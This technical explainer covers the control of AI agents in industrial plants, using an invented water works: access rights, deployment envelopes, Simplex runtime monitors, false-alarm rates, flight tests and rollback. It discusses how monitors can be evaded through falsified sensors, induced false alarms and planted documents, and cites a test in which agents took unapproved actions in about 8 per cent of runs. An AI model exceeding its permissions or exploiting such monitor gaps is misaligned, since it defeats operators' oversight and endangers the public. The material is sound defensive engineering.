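In a traditional design, a device can often send commands simply because it is inside the plant's network. Under zero trust, designers assume that an intruder may already be inside, so they make access depend on who is making each request and in what circumstances. US agencies have issued several guides to applying zero trust in operational technology (OT). The Pentagon's guide, from November 2025, lists 105 activities and outcomes, 84 of which are the minimum, according to MeriTalk. The NSA published its own in October 2026. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* notes that legacy equipment may not support the controls that office systems use, and that the NSA's announcement sets no deadline.

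The April 2026 guide from CISA and its partners says most about permissions. It advises against connecting the sign-in systems of the office and the plant, because an intruder who steals office credentials could otherwise use them to reach the equipment. Remote users should enter through a jump host, a well-protected computer that is the only way in, where the plant can demand a second proof of identity even if the controllers behind it can't. Contractors should have access only during agreed maintenance periods. The plant should record privileged sessions and send the records out through a one-way route, so that someone inside the plant's network can't alter them afterwards.

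These measures would help against the contractor in the water works' threat model, who has an engineer's password. Walid Dimachkie of Appgate, which sells access-control products, recommends a system that enters the password for contractors without showing it to them and lets the owner end a session immediately. The contractor would then have no password to reuse after the job. A contractor could still do damage during the agreed period, though staff watching the session might stop them.

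CISA also allows exceptions that would be considered lax in an office. Operators may share an account if they need to act quickly. There must be a documented way to get emergency access, such as a short-lived, closely audited "break-glass" account that staff use only when normal sign-in fails. For messages between devices, the guide generally prefers digital signatures to full encryption, partly because the process can continue after a certificate expires if the messages are still readable.

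Automatic revocation is a harder case. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, whereas Dimachkie warns against automatic remedies in OT because the affected process could be a supply of clean water. The advice conflicts less than it seems, because the consequences depend on whose rights the system removes. The water works can automatically revoke the agent's right to write the set-point, since the conventional controller is ready to replace it, but it shouldn't automatically disable the duty engineer's account during an overdose.

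### How common excess permissions are

The guides rely mainly on known attack methods and hypothetical examples. The agentic AI guidance doesn't estimate how many agents hold rights they don't need, and CISA gives no figure for its statement that most OT networks lack authentication. Both claims are plausible, but an owner can't use them to estimate the condition of a particular plant.

The exercises described earlier provide some direct observations. In Booz Allen's imitation factory, a gateway was already signed in to 14 devices, but a single purpose-built network can't show how common the problem is. AISI's count of unapproved actions, in about 8 per cent of runs, is closer to a measurement. It shows how often agents in that test misused an overly broad right, their internet access, but not what share of agents' rights are too broad.

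An owner can measure the excess in its own system by dividing the number of unneeded rights by the number granted. Suppose the water-works agent has 12 rights and the logs show that it used four in the past 90 days. The apparent excess is eight out of 12, or 67 per cent. But the agent needs one of those eight, the right to report a failed sensor, and simply had no reason to use it in that period. The true excess is therefore seven out of 12, or 58 per cent. Logs alone tend to overstate the excess in this way, although they can also make a right look necessary when the agent used it for something outside its task.

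The percentage of unneeded rights is useful for tracking one system over time but is a poor measure of danger. Removing six unneeded rights to read tank levels would cut the agent's percentage from 58 (seven of twelve) to 17 (one of six), but would reduce the danger very little if the remaining unneeded right gave access to the dosing limit.

### What permission settings leave out

An access review covers the rights that people have configured, but a software flaw can give an attacker rights that appear in no list. A reviewer who checked every account on a Unitree robot, for example, would have had no reason to expect its Bluetooth flaw. Finding such flaws requires testing, inspecting the code and checking suppliers' security notices.

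Permission settings also don't show whether someone will use a legitimate right in a harmful way. The agent needs to be able to request 3.0 mg/L, but if it does so while the sensor reads too low, it can cause an overdose even though it has no more permission than it needs. Intruders also rely on legitimate rights when they use stolen credentials and the plant's own engineering tools, a practice called living off the land. CISA considers it especially effective in OT, where many devices accept commands without authentication and an attacker's commands can look like normal operation. Narrower rights reduce the damage, but the agent and the engineer must keep enough authority to do their jobs, and that may be enough to cause harm.

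Some actions never pass through the permission system. Staff who add chlorine to the storage tank by hand don't need an account.

The settings may also change the day after the review. The agentic AI guidance recommends recording every change to identities and privileges and regularly auditing the records for drift. At the water works, an engineer might restore the maintenance service's right to write the dosing limit during a night-time fault and forget to remove it. If reviews are annual, the ticket path could stay open for most of a year. An alert whenever an identity gains write access to the limit would let staff close the path the next morning.

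## Monitored deployment envelopes: evidence during operation

Threat models, red-team tests and access reviews describe a system before it runs or at one moment. A runtime monitor covers what happens afterwards. Its value depends on how precisely the owner defined the deployment envelope and on whether the monitor responds in time.

### What an envelope lists

Each entry in an envelope needs a check that a machine or a person can carry out. "Normal river conditions" is too vague, because two engineers could disagree about whether a particular day was normal. For the invented water works, a usable envelope might be:

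| Part | Entry | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Flow of at least 200 litres a second; two chlorine sensors within 0.5 mg/L of each other; conventional controller ready | Flow meter, sensors and a status signal |
| Permitted actions | Set-points from 1.0 to 3.0 mg/L | Pump's controller rejects other values |
| Rate of change | Set-point moves by at most 0.2 mg/L an hour | Pump's controller compares each request with earlier ones |
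| Version | The tested model, instructions and tools | A code computed from the files, which changes if anyone alters them |
| Duration | 30 days | A clock that the agent can't set |

The rate entry limits only the agent's requests, so engineers have to measure separately how fast chlorine can rise if a pump sticks open.

Makers of automated vehicles use a related idea, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of circumstances in which a vehicle must work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that self-driving is easier on freeways or in traffic jams than on city streets. Engineers may therefore assure a system only for certain domains and require it to disengage elsewhere. An ODD describes the surroundings, while a deployment envelope also covers what the system may do, which version may run and for how long.

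Both depend on knowing whether the system is still inside its envelope. The water works can check this with a flow meter. A car may need its cameras and a learned model to judge whether it has entered a construction zone, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this judgment needs assurance too. Otherwise the car could leave its intended conditions without an alert, a problem discussed in the section on incidents.

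### An untrusted controller with a trusted one behind it

The Simplex architecture is a long-established design for acting on what a monitor finds. It pairs an untrusted controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, with a trusted controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module chooses which of them runs the equipment. At the water works, the agent is the untrusted controller and the conventional controller is the trusted one.

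Lui Sha described the approach in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha later illustrated it with sorting. A new, unproven program sorts a list and a checker examines the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but reliable program called BubbleSort sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the new program does.

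Mistakes with physical equipment are harder to undo than a bad list, which the checker can throw away. For example, nobody can take back chlorine that has already entered the water. The decision module therefore has to act while the trusted controller can still keep the plant safe.

Engineers call the wider family of such designs runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the untrusted controller was a person. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Without having to determine why the aircraft was diving, an automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

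The standards body ASTM issued F3269-17, a standard practice for safely bounding the flight behaviour of drones that contain "complex functions". Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as one of these functions. The component may still behave unexpectedly, but the monitor and the switch are supposed to prevent this from affecting safety.

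Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the switch and the backup again when the primary controller changes, since the guarantee comes from those two parts. The envelope still needs its version entry, because the guarantee covers only the limits that engineers have built into the switch. A new version of the water-works agent might find a route to the maintenance account, or trigger the switch so often that the conventional controller was running the plant most of the time. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

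### When the switch has to act

A system can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy every safety limit. Recoverable states are the admissible ones from which the trusted controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. The speeding car is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.

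Let *R* be the set of recoverable states and *x* the present state. Let Reach(*x*, *d*) be every state the system could enter in the time *d* before the decision module's next check. The untrusted controller may stay in charge only if:

Reach(*x*, *d*) ⊆ *R*

In words, every state that could arise before the next check must be one from which the trusted controller can still recover.

Suppose chlorine at the water works can rise by at most 0.05 mg/L a minute. The module checks the level every five minutes, and switching controllers takes another ten, including the lag in the pump and pipes. Chlorine could rise by 0.5 mg/L during those ten minutes, so with a limit of 4 mg/L, the recoverable states are those at or below 3.5 mg/L. It could rise by another 0.25 mg/L between checks, so the agent may stay in charge only at or below 3.25 mg/L.

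| Chlorine when the trouble starts | At the next check | Peak, after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 mg/L | 3.25 mg/L | 3.75 mg/L |
| 3.25 mg/L | 3.5 mg/L | 4.0 mg/L |
| 3.5 mg/L | 3.75 mg/L | 4.25 mg/L |

The table assumes that the next check detects the problem. Under that assumption, a start at 3.0 stays below the 4.0 limit by 0.25, while a start at 3.5 exceeds it.

Suppose the agent has run for a year with set-points up to 3.0, and every handover has kept the water below 3.8. The owner now wants to let the agent request set-points up to 3.5. The year's record can't support this change, even though the agent, the monitor and the conventional controller are unchanged, because they kept the water below 3.8 partly by always starting from a lower level.

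The envelope includes a minimum flow because changes in the surroundings matter too. If engineers measured the rise of 0.05 mg/L a minute at the minimum flow of 200 litres a second, the same pump could raise the concentration roughly twice as fast at half that flow. A concentration that started at 3.0 mg/L would then peak at about 4.5 mg/L.

The calculation also exposes a flaw in the earlier hazard analysis's requirement that dosing be handed over when the two sensors differ by more than 0.5 mg/L. If the agent's sensor reads 3.0 and the water is at 3.5, the difference has not yet triggered a handover. Fifteen minutes later the water could be at 4.25. The owner could reduce the permitted difference to 0.2, which would give a peak of 3.95, or shorten the response from 15 minutes to ten. Thapa and colleagues propose the time from detection to containment as one of five criteria for judging AI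 in critical infrastructure, and here that time determines whether the water stays within the limit.

Designers apply the condition in different ways. The 3.25 threshold comes from shrinking the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one time step, a method that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes as common. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module instead predicts the next state from the untrusted controller's proposed command. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the module repeatedly computes everywhere a vehicle could go in a short period, and switches if that region touches an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach. Prediction generally lets the untrusted controller do more, but it takes computing time that a small industrial controller may not have. *Context-dependent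 Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions designs that use a stored safe command if the calculation runs out of time.

The module also needs a rule for returning control. If it returned control as soon as chlorine fell below the threshold, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* requires a minimum period under the trusted controller, called a dwell time, so that the system settles before control returns. Repairing whatever caused the switch is a separate task, covered by rollback and recovery.

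### Why most alarms can be false

Some monitors look for signs of an attack instead of checking a fixed limit. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect that as operators gain experience, safety thresholds will shift from set-points towards anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour. An attack detector may give an earlier warning, but because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

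Suppose an attack occurs in one of every 10,000 five-minute intervals. The monitor raises an alarm in 99 per cent of the intervals with an attack and in 1 per cent of those without. In a million intervals there are 100 attacks, and the monitor detects 99. The other 999,900 intervals produce 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,098 alarms in total, 99 are real, or just under 1 per cent.

Even if the monitor caught all 100 attacks, the share of its alarms that were real would still be about 1 per cent. Reducing false alarms to one in every 10,000 quiet intervals would raise that share to about half.

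A day has 288 five-minute intervals, so the operators would get about three false alarms a day and a real one about every five weeks. Someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 times in 100, which makes it hard to keep investigating them properly. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that alarm errors distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further mistakes. The agencies tell owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, as this calculation does.

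Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also use up the whole safety margin. The second check takes five more minutes, so trouble that starts at 3.0 mg/L would peak at 4.0. If false alarms were independent, only one pair of checks in 10,000 would produce two when nothing is wrong. Often they aren't independent, because a dirty probe can set one off at every check until somebody cleans it.

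The plant could instead switch controllers automatically at every alarm. With a dwell time of two hours, three false alarms a day would keep the agent out of use for about six hours a day. The water works can tolerate that because the conventional controller is adequate, but a driverless car that braked hard three times a day for no reason would be a hazard. An attacker might also set off alarms, hoping that tired staff would turn off the monitor.

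The 99 per cent detection rate is also questionable. It was measured on the attacks used to test the monitor, and an attacker who understands the monitor will look for one that it misses.

In flight testing, pilots push an aircraft towards limits that engineers don't yet know exactly, so a monitor has to predict trouble early enough for the pilot to abandon the manoeuvre. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets its alert threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to meet a stated error rate. The examples are simulated flights, so the stated rate presumably holds only as far as the simulation resembles the real aircraft.

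### Runtime assurance in flight

The strongest physical tests of runtime assurance come from the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system called Guardrails on the aircraft during five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to exceed its limits.

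Guardrails blends two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the turn began now and finds the smallest margin to any limit during it. When that margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over.

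In one test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. In other tests, the pilot repeatedly turned towards a geofence, the boundary of a permitted area, and the aircraft never crossed it. The team reports success on all 14 test points.

The aircraft exceeded its limit of four times the force of gravity by fractions of one g. Guardrails had kept its commands within the limit, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the team's model, which treats the F-16 as a single point and leaves out the wind. The overshoots were harmless, and Singletary and colleagues explain how a small extra margin would remove them. The overshoots still show that a mathematical guarantee applies to the model of a system, and that the owner needs physical tests to find out how far the real system departs from that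 model. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits as control passed repeatedly between the pilot and the backup.

These flights are good evidence that the filter can withstand a hostile human, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a hostile AI, which could change its commands many times a second and might exploit the lag that caused the overshoots. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops such safety technology, so an independent repeat would be useful.

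AI had already flown the same aircraft in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes the Pentagon as saying that, ahead of formal verification methods, the team devised new ways to train the AI agents to meet safety requirements, including collision avoidance, and to test whether they did.

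The fact that the safety switch went unused is evidence about the AI, but it doesn't show whether the switch would have been an effective safeguard. In the head-on engagements the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, and a safety pilot probably could not have recognised an error and taken over in that time. The team also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the 21 flights, so the flights cannot all count as experience with one version.

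Other experiments combine a learned controller with an automatic backup, mostly under less demanding conditions. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a detailed simulation of the X-62A in which a neural network trained by trial and error flew towards another aircraft, and the runtime assurance system had to steer it away. Assured Autonomy describes a taxiing demonstration with Boeing software in which engineers gave the learned component a simulated defect, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Planting a defect is particularly useful because it gives the monitor a known fault to detect. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests on small drones in which the risk monitor ran independently of the autopilot and could start an emergency procedure by itself or leave it to the pilot.

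### Reading a quiet record

If the water works' monitor has recorded no breaches for three months, the owner faces the same difficulty as the DARPA team, because the monitor may have missed something. The owner can reduce this uncertainty by deliberately triggering an alarm, for example by placing the second sensor's probe in a sample with 3.5 mg/L of chlorine. Staff would then time the switch to the conventional controller. Repeating the test every month would also check most of the 15 minutes on which the safety calculation depends.

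Smaller deviations are also useful evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss safety performance indicators, measurements that test a lesser claim supporting the main one. If the main claim is that a car won't hit pedestrians, a lesser one might be that it stays a metre away from them. Frequent breaches by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, while frequent breaches across the fleet suggest a flaw in the design or in the argument for its safety. The water works could count the minutes each week that chlorine spends above 3.0 mg/L. A rising count would give the owner a reason to investigate before chlorine came close to the 4.0 mg/L limit.

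### Monitors that share the bad sensor

In the usual Simplex design, according to *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive the same sensor data. This can protect against a badly behaved controller but not against a false sensor reading. If an intruder makes the chlorine sensor read too low, the decision module detects no fault, and the conventional controller would overdose the water just as the agent would. The Guardrails flights did not test this weakness, because the pilot attacked through the controls and did not tamper with the aircraft's sensors.

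Automated cars have a subtler version of it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety systems that check a car's planned movements, such as REDriver, which compares them with Chinese traffic law. The check relies on the car's own perception software for its picture of the road, so it can't account for a pedestrian that the software has missed.

Separate sensors help, which is why the water works has a second one on its own wiring. Two sensors that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million if their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can feasibly demonstrate independence at that level, partly because some situations are hard for every sensor. At the water works, a technician might calibrate both probes with the same faulty solution, and both would then give the same wrong reading. An owner can reduce this risk by using two types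 of sensor and two calibration supplies, and having someone test a water sample by hand.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if its safety controller, here the conventional backup, and its decision module run correctly. An intruder who can reprogram the backup can defeat this protection without deceiving a sensor. The access review therefore has to cover the backup as strictly as it covers the agent.

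### Guarding the model or trusting it

Engineers disagree about how much of this effort should go into the model. Bloomfield and Rushby favour trusting the AI as little as possible and relying on simpler components to guard it, which they call the dependability perspective. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek assurance for the AI through careful training, internal guardrails and examination.

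They argue mainly from the level of confidence that dangerous systems need. Commercial aircraft must limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support that figure, so engineers also rely on a thorough understanding of the design. Nobody yet understands a large neural network that well, but engineers can fully understand the design of a simple guard. Methods that guarantee a network's resistance to small changes in its input have so far worked only on relatively simple systems, and they don't establish that the network interpreted the original input correctly.

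One argument against relying on simple guards is that they are crude. A guard that only brakes can't prevent every kind of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side collisions at intersections. A guard with better perception could detect danger earlier and respond more gently, but such perception currently needs AI. A guard also enforces only the limits its designers thought of, while a well-trained model might avoid harms that nobody listed.

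But an AI guard needs its own assurance. In the earlier robot experiments, for example, the learned guard let many unsafe trials through, even on familiar tasks.

Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both approaches and suggest combining them in layers, as nuclear plants do. A plant's ordinary control system keeps it running efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a separate shutdown system provides the assurance. In a car, the primary AI might take an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A second AI, designed to be cautious, would treat it as an unknown obstruction and change lanes. If both failed to act, a simple emergency system would brake. The cautious AI makes emergency braking rarer, but the safety claim doesn't depend on that AI. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having several simple guards for different circumstances,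 such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on highways.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also argue against making the model the trusted core of a system. They would let large models interpret scenes and draft specifications, have independent tools check the results, and put a Simplex layer around the learned controller. They also want each learned component to come with written assumptions, including sensor quality, response times and operating domain, and to report "unknown" when an assumption fails. This is a research agenda, not a tested design. The government agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

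The better choice depends largely on whether a simple sensor can measure the hazard. Chlorine is easy to measure, so the water works has little reason to rely on the agent's judgment to stay within the 4.0 mg/L limit. A kitchen robot has no comparable instrument for telling whether a knife is about to touch someone's hand, so its owner has to rely more on the model and can claim less. Sometimes the owner can change the job instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic. Similarly, a robot arm could work behind a fence, and a light beam across the opening could stop the arm whenever someone reaches in.

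## Rollback and recovery: evidence from tests and exercises

When a monitor hands the equipment to a trusted controller, the faulty agent loses control but is still installed, and its effects on the equipment remain. Rollback is only part of the repair work that staff then have to do. A rollback plan, which owners often cite as a reason to accept a risky update, protects them only if it works and only against damage that can be reversed.

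### What staff can and cannot roll back

The invented water works must be able to restore its software and model, configuration and learned memory, permissions and credentials, and the physical process, here the chlorine in the water.

Software and models are the easiest because they are files. Staff copy the old files back and check their codes against the record.

Configuration includes the dosing limit and the agent's instructions. Learned memory is what the agent has stored from its own work, such as notes on how the river changes after rain. Staff can easily overlook this memory because it isn't part of the supplier's package. If it contains a false contamination report from an outsider, the old model may read the report and request more chlorine, just as the new one did. Staff therefore need to restore a copy of the memory from before the report arrived, which also removes anything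 useful the agent has stored since.

Staff can also restore permissions from an earlier record, but that record may be less secure than the current one. If the works disabled a contractor's account on Tuesday and restores Monday's permissions on Wednesday, the contractor can sign in again. If a thief has copied a credential, restoring it doesn't help, and staff have to cancel it and issue a new one.

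The physical process has no stored copy to restore. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery*, note that returning a plant to an earlier state is usually costly and, for irreversible processes, impossible. A robot arm can move back to where it started, but that doesn't repair a cup it broke. Staff have to bring the process from its present state to a safe one.

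Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, define recovery by a target condition, which need not be the system's state before the attack. Recovery begins when the physical state fails that condition and ends when the state meets it. Designers can also require the state to keep meeting the condition for a time. In one example, a driverless car has recovered once it is parked on the shoulder of the road, wherever it was before the attack.

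### One hundred cubic metres of water

Suppose the water works has two treatment lines, each carrying 400 cubic metres an hour, and tries a new version of the agent on one line first. Dirtier river water arrives and needs 2.0 mg/L of chlorine, but the new version leaves the set-point at 1.0. Five minutes later the duty engineer notices, hands dosing to the conventional controller with a set-point of 2.0, and starts the rollback. The old model is back five minutes after that. The handover takes its usual ten minutes to correct the dose, so the line has produced wrongly dosed water for 15 minutes:

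400 m³ per hour × 0.25 hours = 100 m³

Reloading the old model had no effect on those 100 cubic metres. Correcting the dose from 1.0 to 2.0 mg/L would also have taken five hours, because the deployment envelope limits increases in the agent's set-point to 0.2 mg/L an hour.

Meanwhile, the water is moving towards the town. If the pipes and tank after the dosing pump hold 200 cubic metres, the first wrongly dosed water reaches the outlet after 30 minutes and the last after 45. The engineer noticed at five minutes, which leaves 25 minutes to open a valve that diverts the flow to a holding basin. Because water mixes in a tank, staff would in practice start earlier and divert more than 100 cubic metres. They can then chlorinate and test the diverted water, or throw it away. In the meantime, the other line and the town's stored water have to meet demand.

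If the engineer had noticed only after 40 minutes, the rollback would still have taken five minutes, but about 67 cubic metres would already have flowed out towards the town, and the works would have had to warn its customers.

### A usable plan

The water works' plan might contain these entries:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The monitor hands over control, a hand-tested sample is outside its limits, or the supplier reports a serious flaw |
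| Authority | The duty engineer, who doesn't need a manager's approval |
| Trusted copy | The last tested model, instructions, tools, memory and settings, on a drive that staff normally keep disconnected |
| Order of steps | Hand dosing to the conventional controller and remove the agent's write access; divert the water; copy the logs; restore the files; replace the credentials |
| Time limit | 25 minutes to divert the water; if staff miss it, they warn customers |
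| Manual operation | Two operators on each shift who can set the pump by hand and test the water |
| Checks before restart | File codes match, both sensors agree with a hand test, and the old version handles a recording of the dirty river water correctly in simulation |
| Access left behind | Staff compare accounts, scheduled jobs, open connections and firmware with the approved list, and remove the rest |

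The order matters because some steps can undo others. If the agent still had write access, it could change the settings while staff were restoring them. Staff copy the logs early because restoring files may overwrite evidence of what went wrong. The handover comes at the start because stopping the agent without a replacement would leave nobody adjusting the dose. *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Li, Wang and Zhang) makes the same objection to the common practice of crashing a program when a security check fails. Crashing protects the data but can be catastrophic if physical equipment needs the program's next command on time. The paper's alternative, Gecko, tries to recover the program instead.

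A recovery step can also give an attacker a new way in, for example if staff open a remote connection so the supplier can help. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) formally requires a robust recovery strategy to bring the system to a protected set of states without giving the attacker a chance to interfere on the way.

Choosing a trustworthy backup is harder after an intrusion than after a faulty update. If an intruder was in the system for three weeks before anyone noticed, every backup from those weeks may contain the intruder's changes. The operator therefore needs several backups of different ages and some estimate of when the intrusion began.

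Access left behind can remain even after staff restore the agent perfectly. In the earlier example, the scheduled job that renewed the agent's credential belongs to the plant's task scheduler, so it would keep running after staff reinstalled an older version of the agent.

Many owners would struggle to write the rollback step that removes an AI system's write access. In a SANS Institute survey on AI threats to industrial systems, 26 per cent of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, and another 26 per cent of answers were "unsure". Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that these systems typically involve an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and that no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands.

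### When the old version has a known flaw

In a rollback attack, also called a downgrade attack, an attacker makes a device reinstall an earlier software version with a weakness that the supplier has since fixed. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that the supplier made the file and that nobody has altered it, and both are true of the vulnerable version. Designers therefore often make devices reject any version older than the one they are running, which also prevents the owner from rolling back.

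Uptane, an open design for software updates in cars, shows how to separate the two cases. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and Southwest Research Institute developed it. A car checks signed instructions from two sources. The image repository lists every approved file, and its signing keys can stay offline, where they are hard to steal. The director repository specifies which of those files each car should install, so its keys have to be online. The signed instructions carry version numbers and expiry dates, so an attacker can't simply replay old ones.

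Each file can also carry a release counter. The car rejects a file whose counter is lower than that of the file it already has, but accepts an older file with an equal counter. The manufacturer can therefore leave the counter alone for ordinary releases and raise it only when a release repairs a weakness that must not return. At the water works, this could look as follows:

| Agent version | What changed | Release counter |
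|---|---|---|
| 4 | Contains a flaw that lets a planted document file maintenance tickets | 1 |
| 5 | Repairs the flaw | 2 |
| 6 | Adds features, but doses dirty water badly | 2 |

The works can go from version 6 back to version 5 but not to version 4. An attacker who took over the director repository could also order a return to version 5, which would be a nuisance but would not reintroduce the flaw.

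The scheme depends on the supplier knowing which releases repair serious weaknesses. It also offers no good fallback if version 5 doses badly too, because version 4, which would then be the last version that doses properly, is vulnerable. The works should run on its conventional controller until the supplier issues a version 7 that combines version 4's behaviour with the repair. The supplier could instead sign version 4 again with a higher counter, but that would defeat the protection for everyone who installed that copy. A plan that names only "the previous version" as its trusted copy does not address this problem.

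### Recovering when the sensors are wrong

To steer a process to safety, a controller needs to know its present state, and an attacker may have falsified the sensors that measure it. Kong and colleagues proposed a way round this with checkpoints, which are saved records of a system's state. When an ordinary program fails, it returns to its last checkpoint and repeats the work. They keep that method for the controller's own data. For the plant, they take the last trustworthy measurement and the commands sent since then, and calculate what the state should be now. They call this rolling forward, and for a linear system the calculation is:

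x̂<sub>k</sub> = A<sup>N</sup> x̄<sub>k−N</sub> + Σ<sub>i=1…N</sub> A<sup>i−1</sup> B u<sub>k−i</sub>

Here x̄<sub>k−N</sub> is the state at the checkpoint, N steps ago, and each u is a command sent since. A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and B describes the effect of a command.

Suppose incoming water dilutes the chlorine in a tank by 10 per cent every five minutes. The last trusted reading was 2.0 mg/L, and the pump has added 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 mg/L over the three intervals since. The concentration should have risen to 2.1, then 2.19, then 2.47. If the sensor now reads 1.0, the controller can ignore that reading and work from 2.47.

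The estimate gets less accurate with time. If the trusted reading could be off by 0.1 mg/L and each step could add an unpredicted 0.05 mg/L, the estimate could be off by 0.21 mg/L after 15 minutes and 0.39 mg/L after an hour. Rolling forward can therefore substitute for a sensor while staff repair it, but not indefinitely.

Because detection takes time, an attack may have started well before the alarm, and the most recent records may be false. Kong and colleagues hold new records in a buffer and accept one as a checkpoint only when it is older than the period the detector examines. One detector they cite needs 100 seconds of data. A longer period makes a false checkpoint less likely, but it lengthens the calculation and increases the error. False records from an undetected attack will still end up in the checkpoints. The method also assumes that the record of commands is true, which fails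 if the attacker controls the pump as well as the sensor.

The calculation needs a model of the plant but not of the controller, so it should work whether a conventional program or a learned agent sent the commands. Kong and colleagues evaluated it in simulations and illustrated it with an unmanned vehicle. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) extended the approach to nonlinear systems and those with several layers of control, and examined how much saving checkpoints less often reduces accuracy.

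Recovery requires knowing the system's state and then returning the system to a safe one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, designed a recovery controller that discards the poisoned data, estimates the current state and predicts which states the system can reach. The linear approximations simplify the system's behaviour, which makes the calculation faster but less exact. Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Data-Predictive Attack-Recovery for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems*, claim a stronger result for sensor attacks, a guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state, reaches a target set of states by a deadline and stays there for a specified period.

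That guarantee makes the demanding assumption that the data reveal which sensors the attacker has compromised. Lu and colleagues describe a 2014 result on how many false sensors a system can tolerate and still reconstruct its true state. With p sensors, the maximum is p/2 − 1, rounded up. A system with five sensors can tolerate two false ones, and a system with three can tolerate one, but a system with two can tolerate none. When the water works' two chlorine sensors disagree, staff can't tell from the readings alone which is wrong. They need a third source, such as a sample tested by hand or an estimate of the dose based on how quickly the chlorine store empties. Lu and colleagues call this kind of estimate implicit redundancy, because a different component supplies the missing information.

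The time available for recovery depends on the process. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates three connected subsystems that keep an average temperature above a threshold. In one case an attacker compromises all three at once. Two have recovery times of 0.0116 seconds, but the third, with a recovery time of 0.140 seconds, fails to recover, and the average temperature falls below the threshold. When all the recovery times meet the condition derived in the study, the system stays safe in every simulated attack scenario. A delay of 0.140 seconds would make no difference to the water works, so an owner can judge a supplier's claim of "fast recovery" only by comparing it with the time the equipment allows.

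Security work can also use up that time. *REPOSE* (2026) selects security operations for controllers that can miss only a few deadlines, based on how much time the controller can spare. A thorough clean-up that makes the controller miss too many commands could itself cause an accident.

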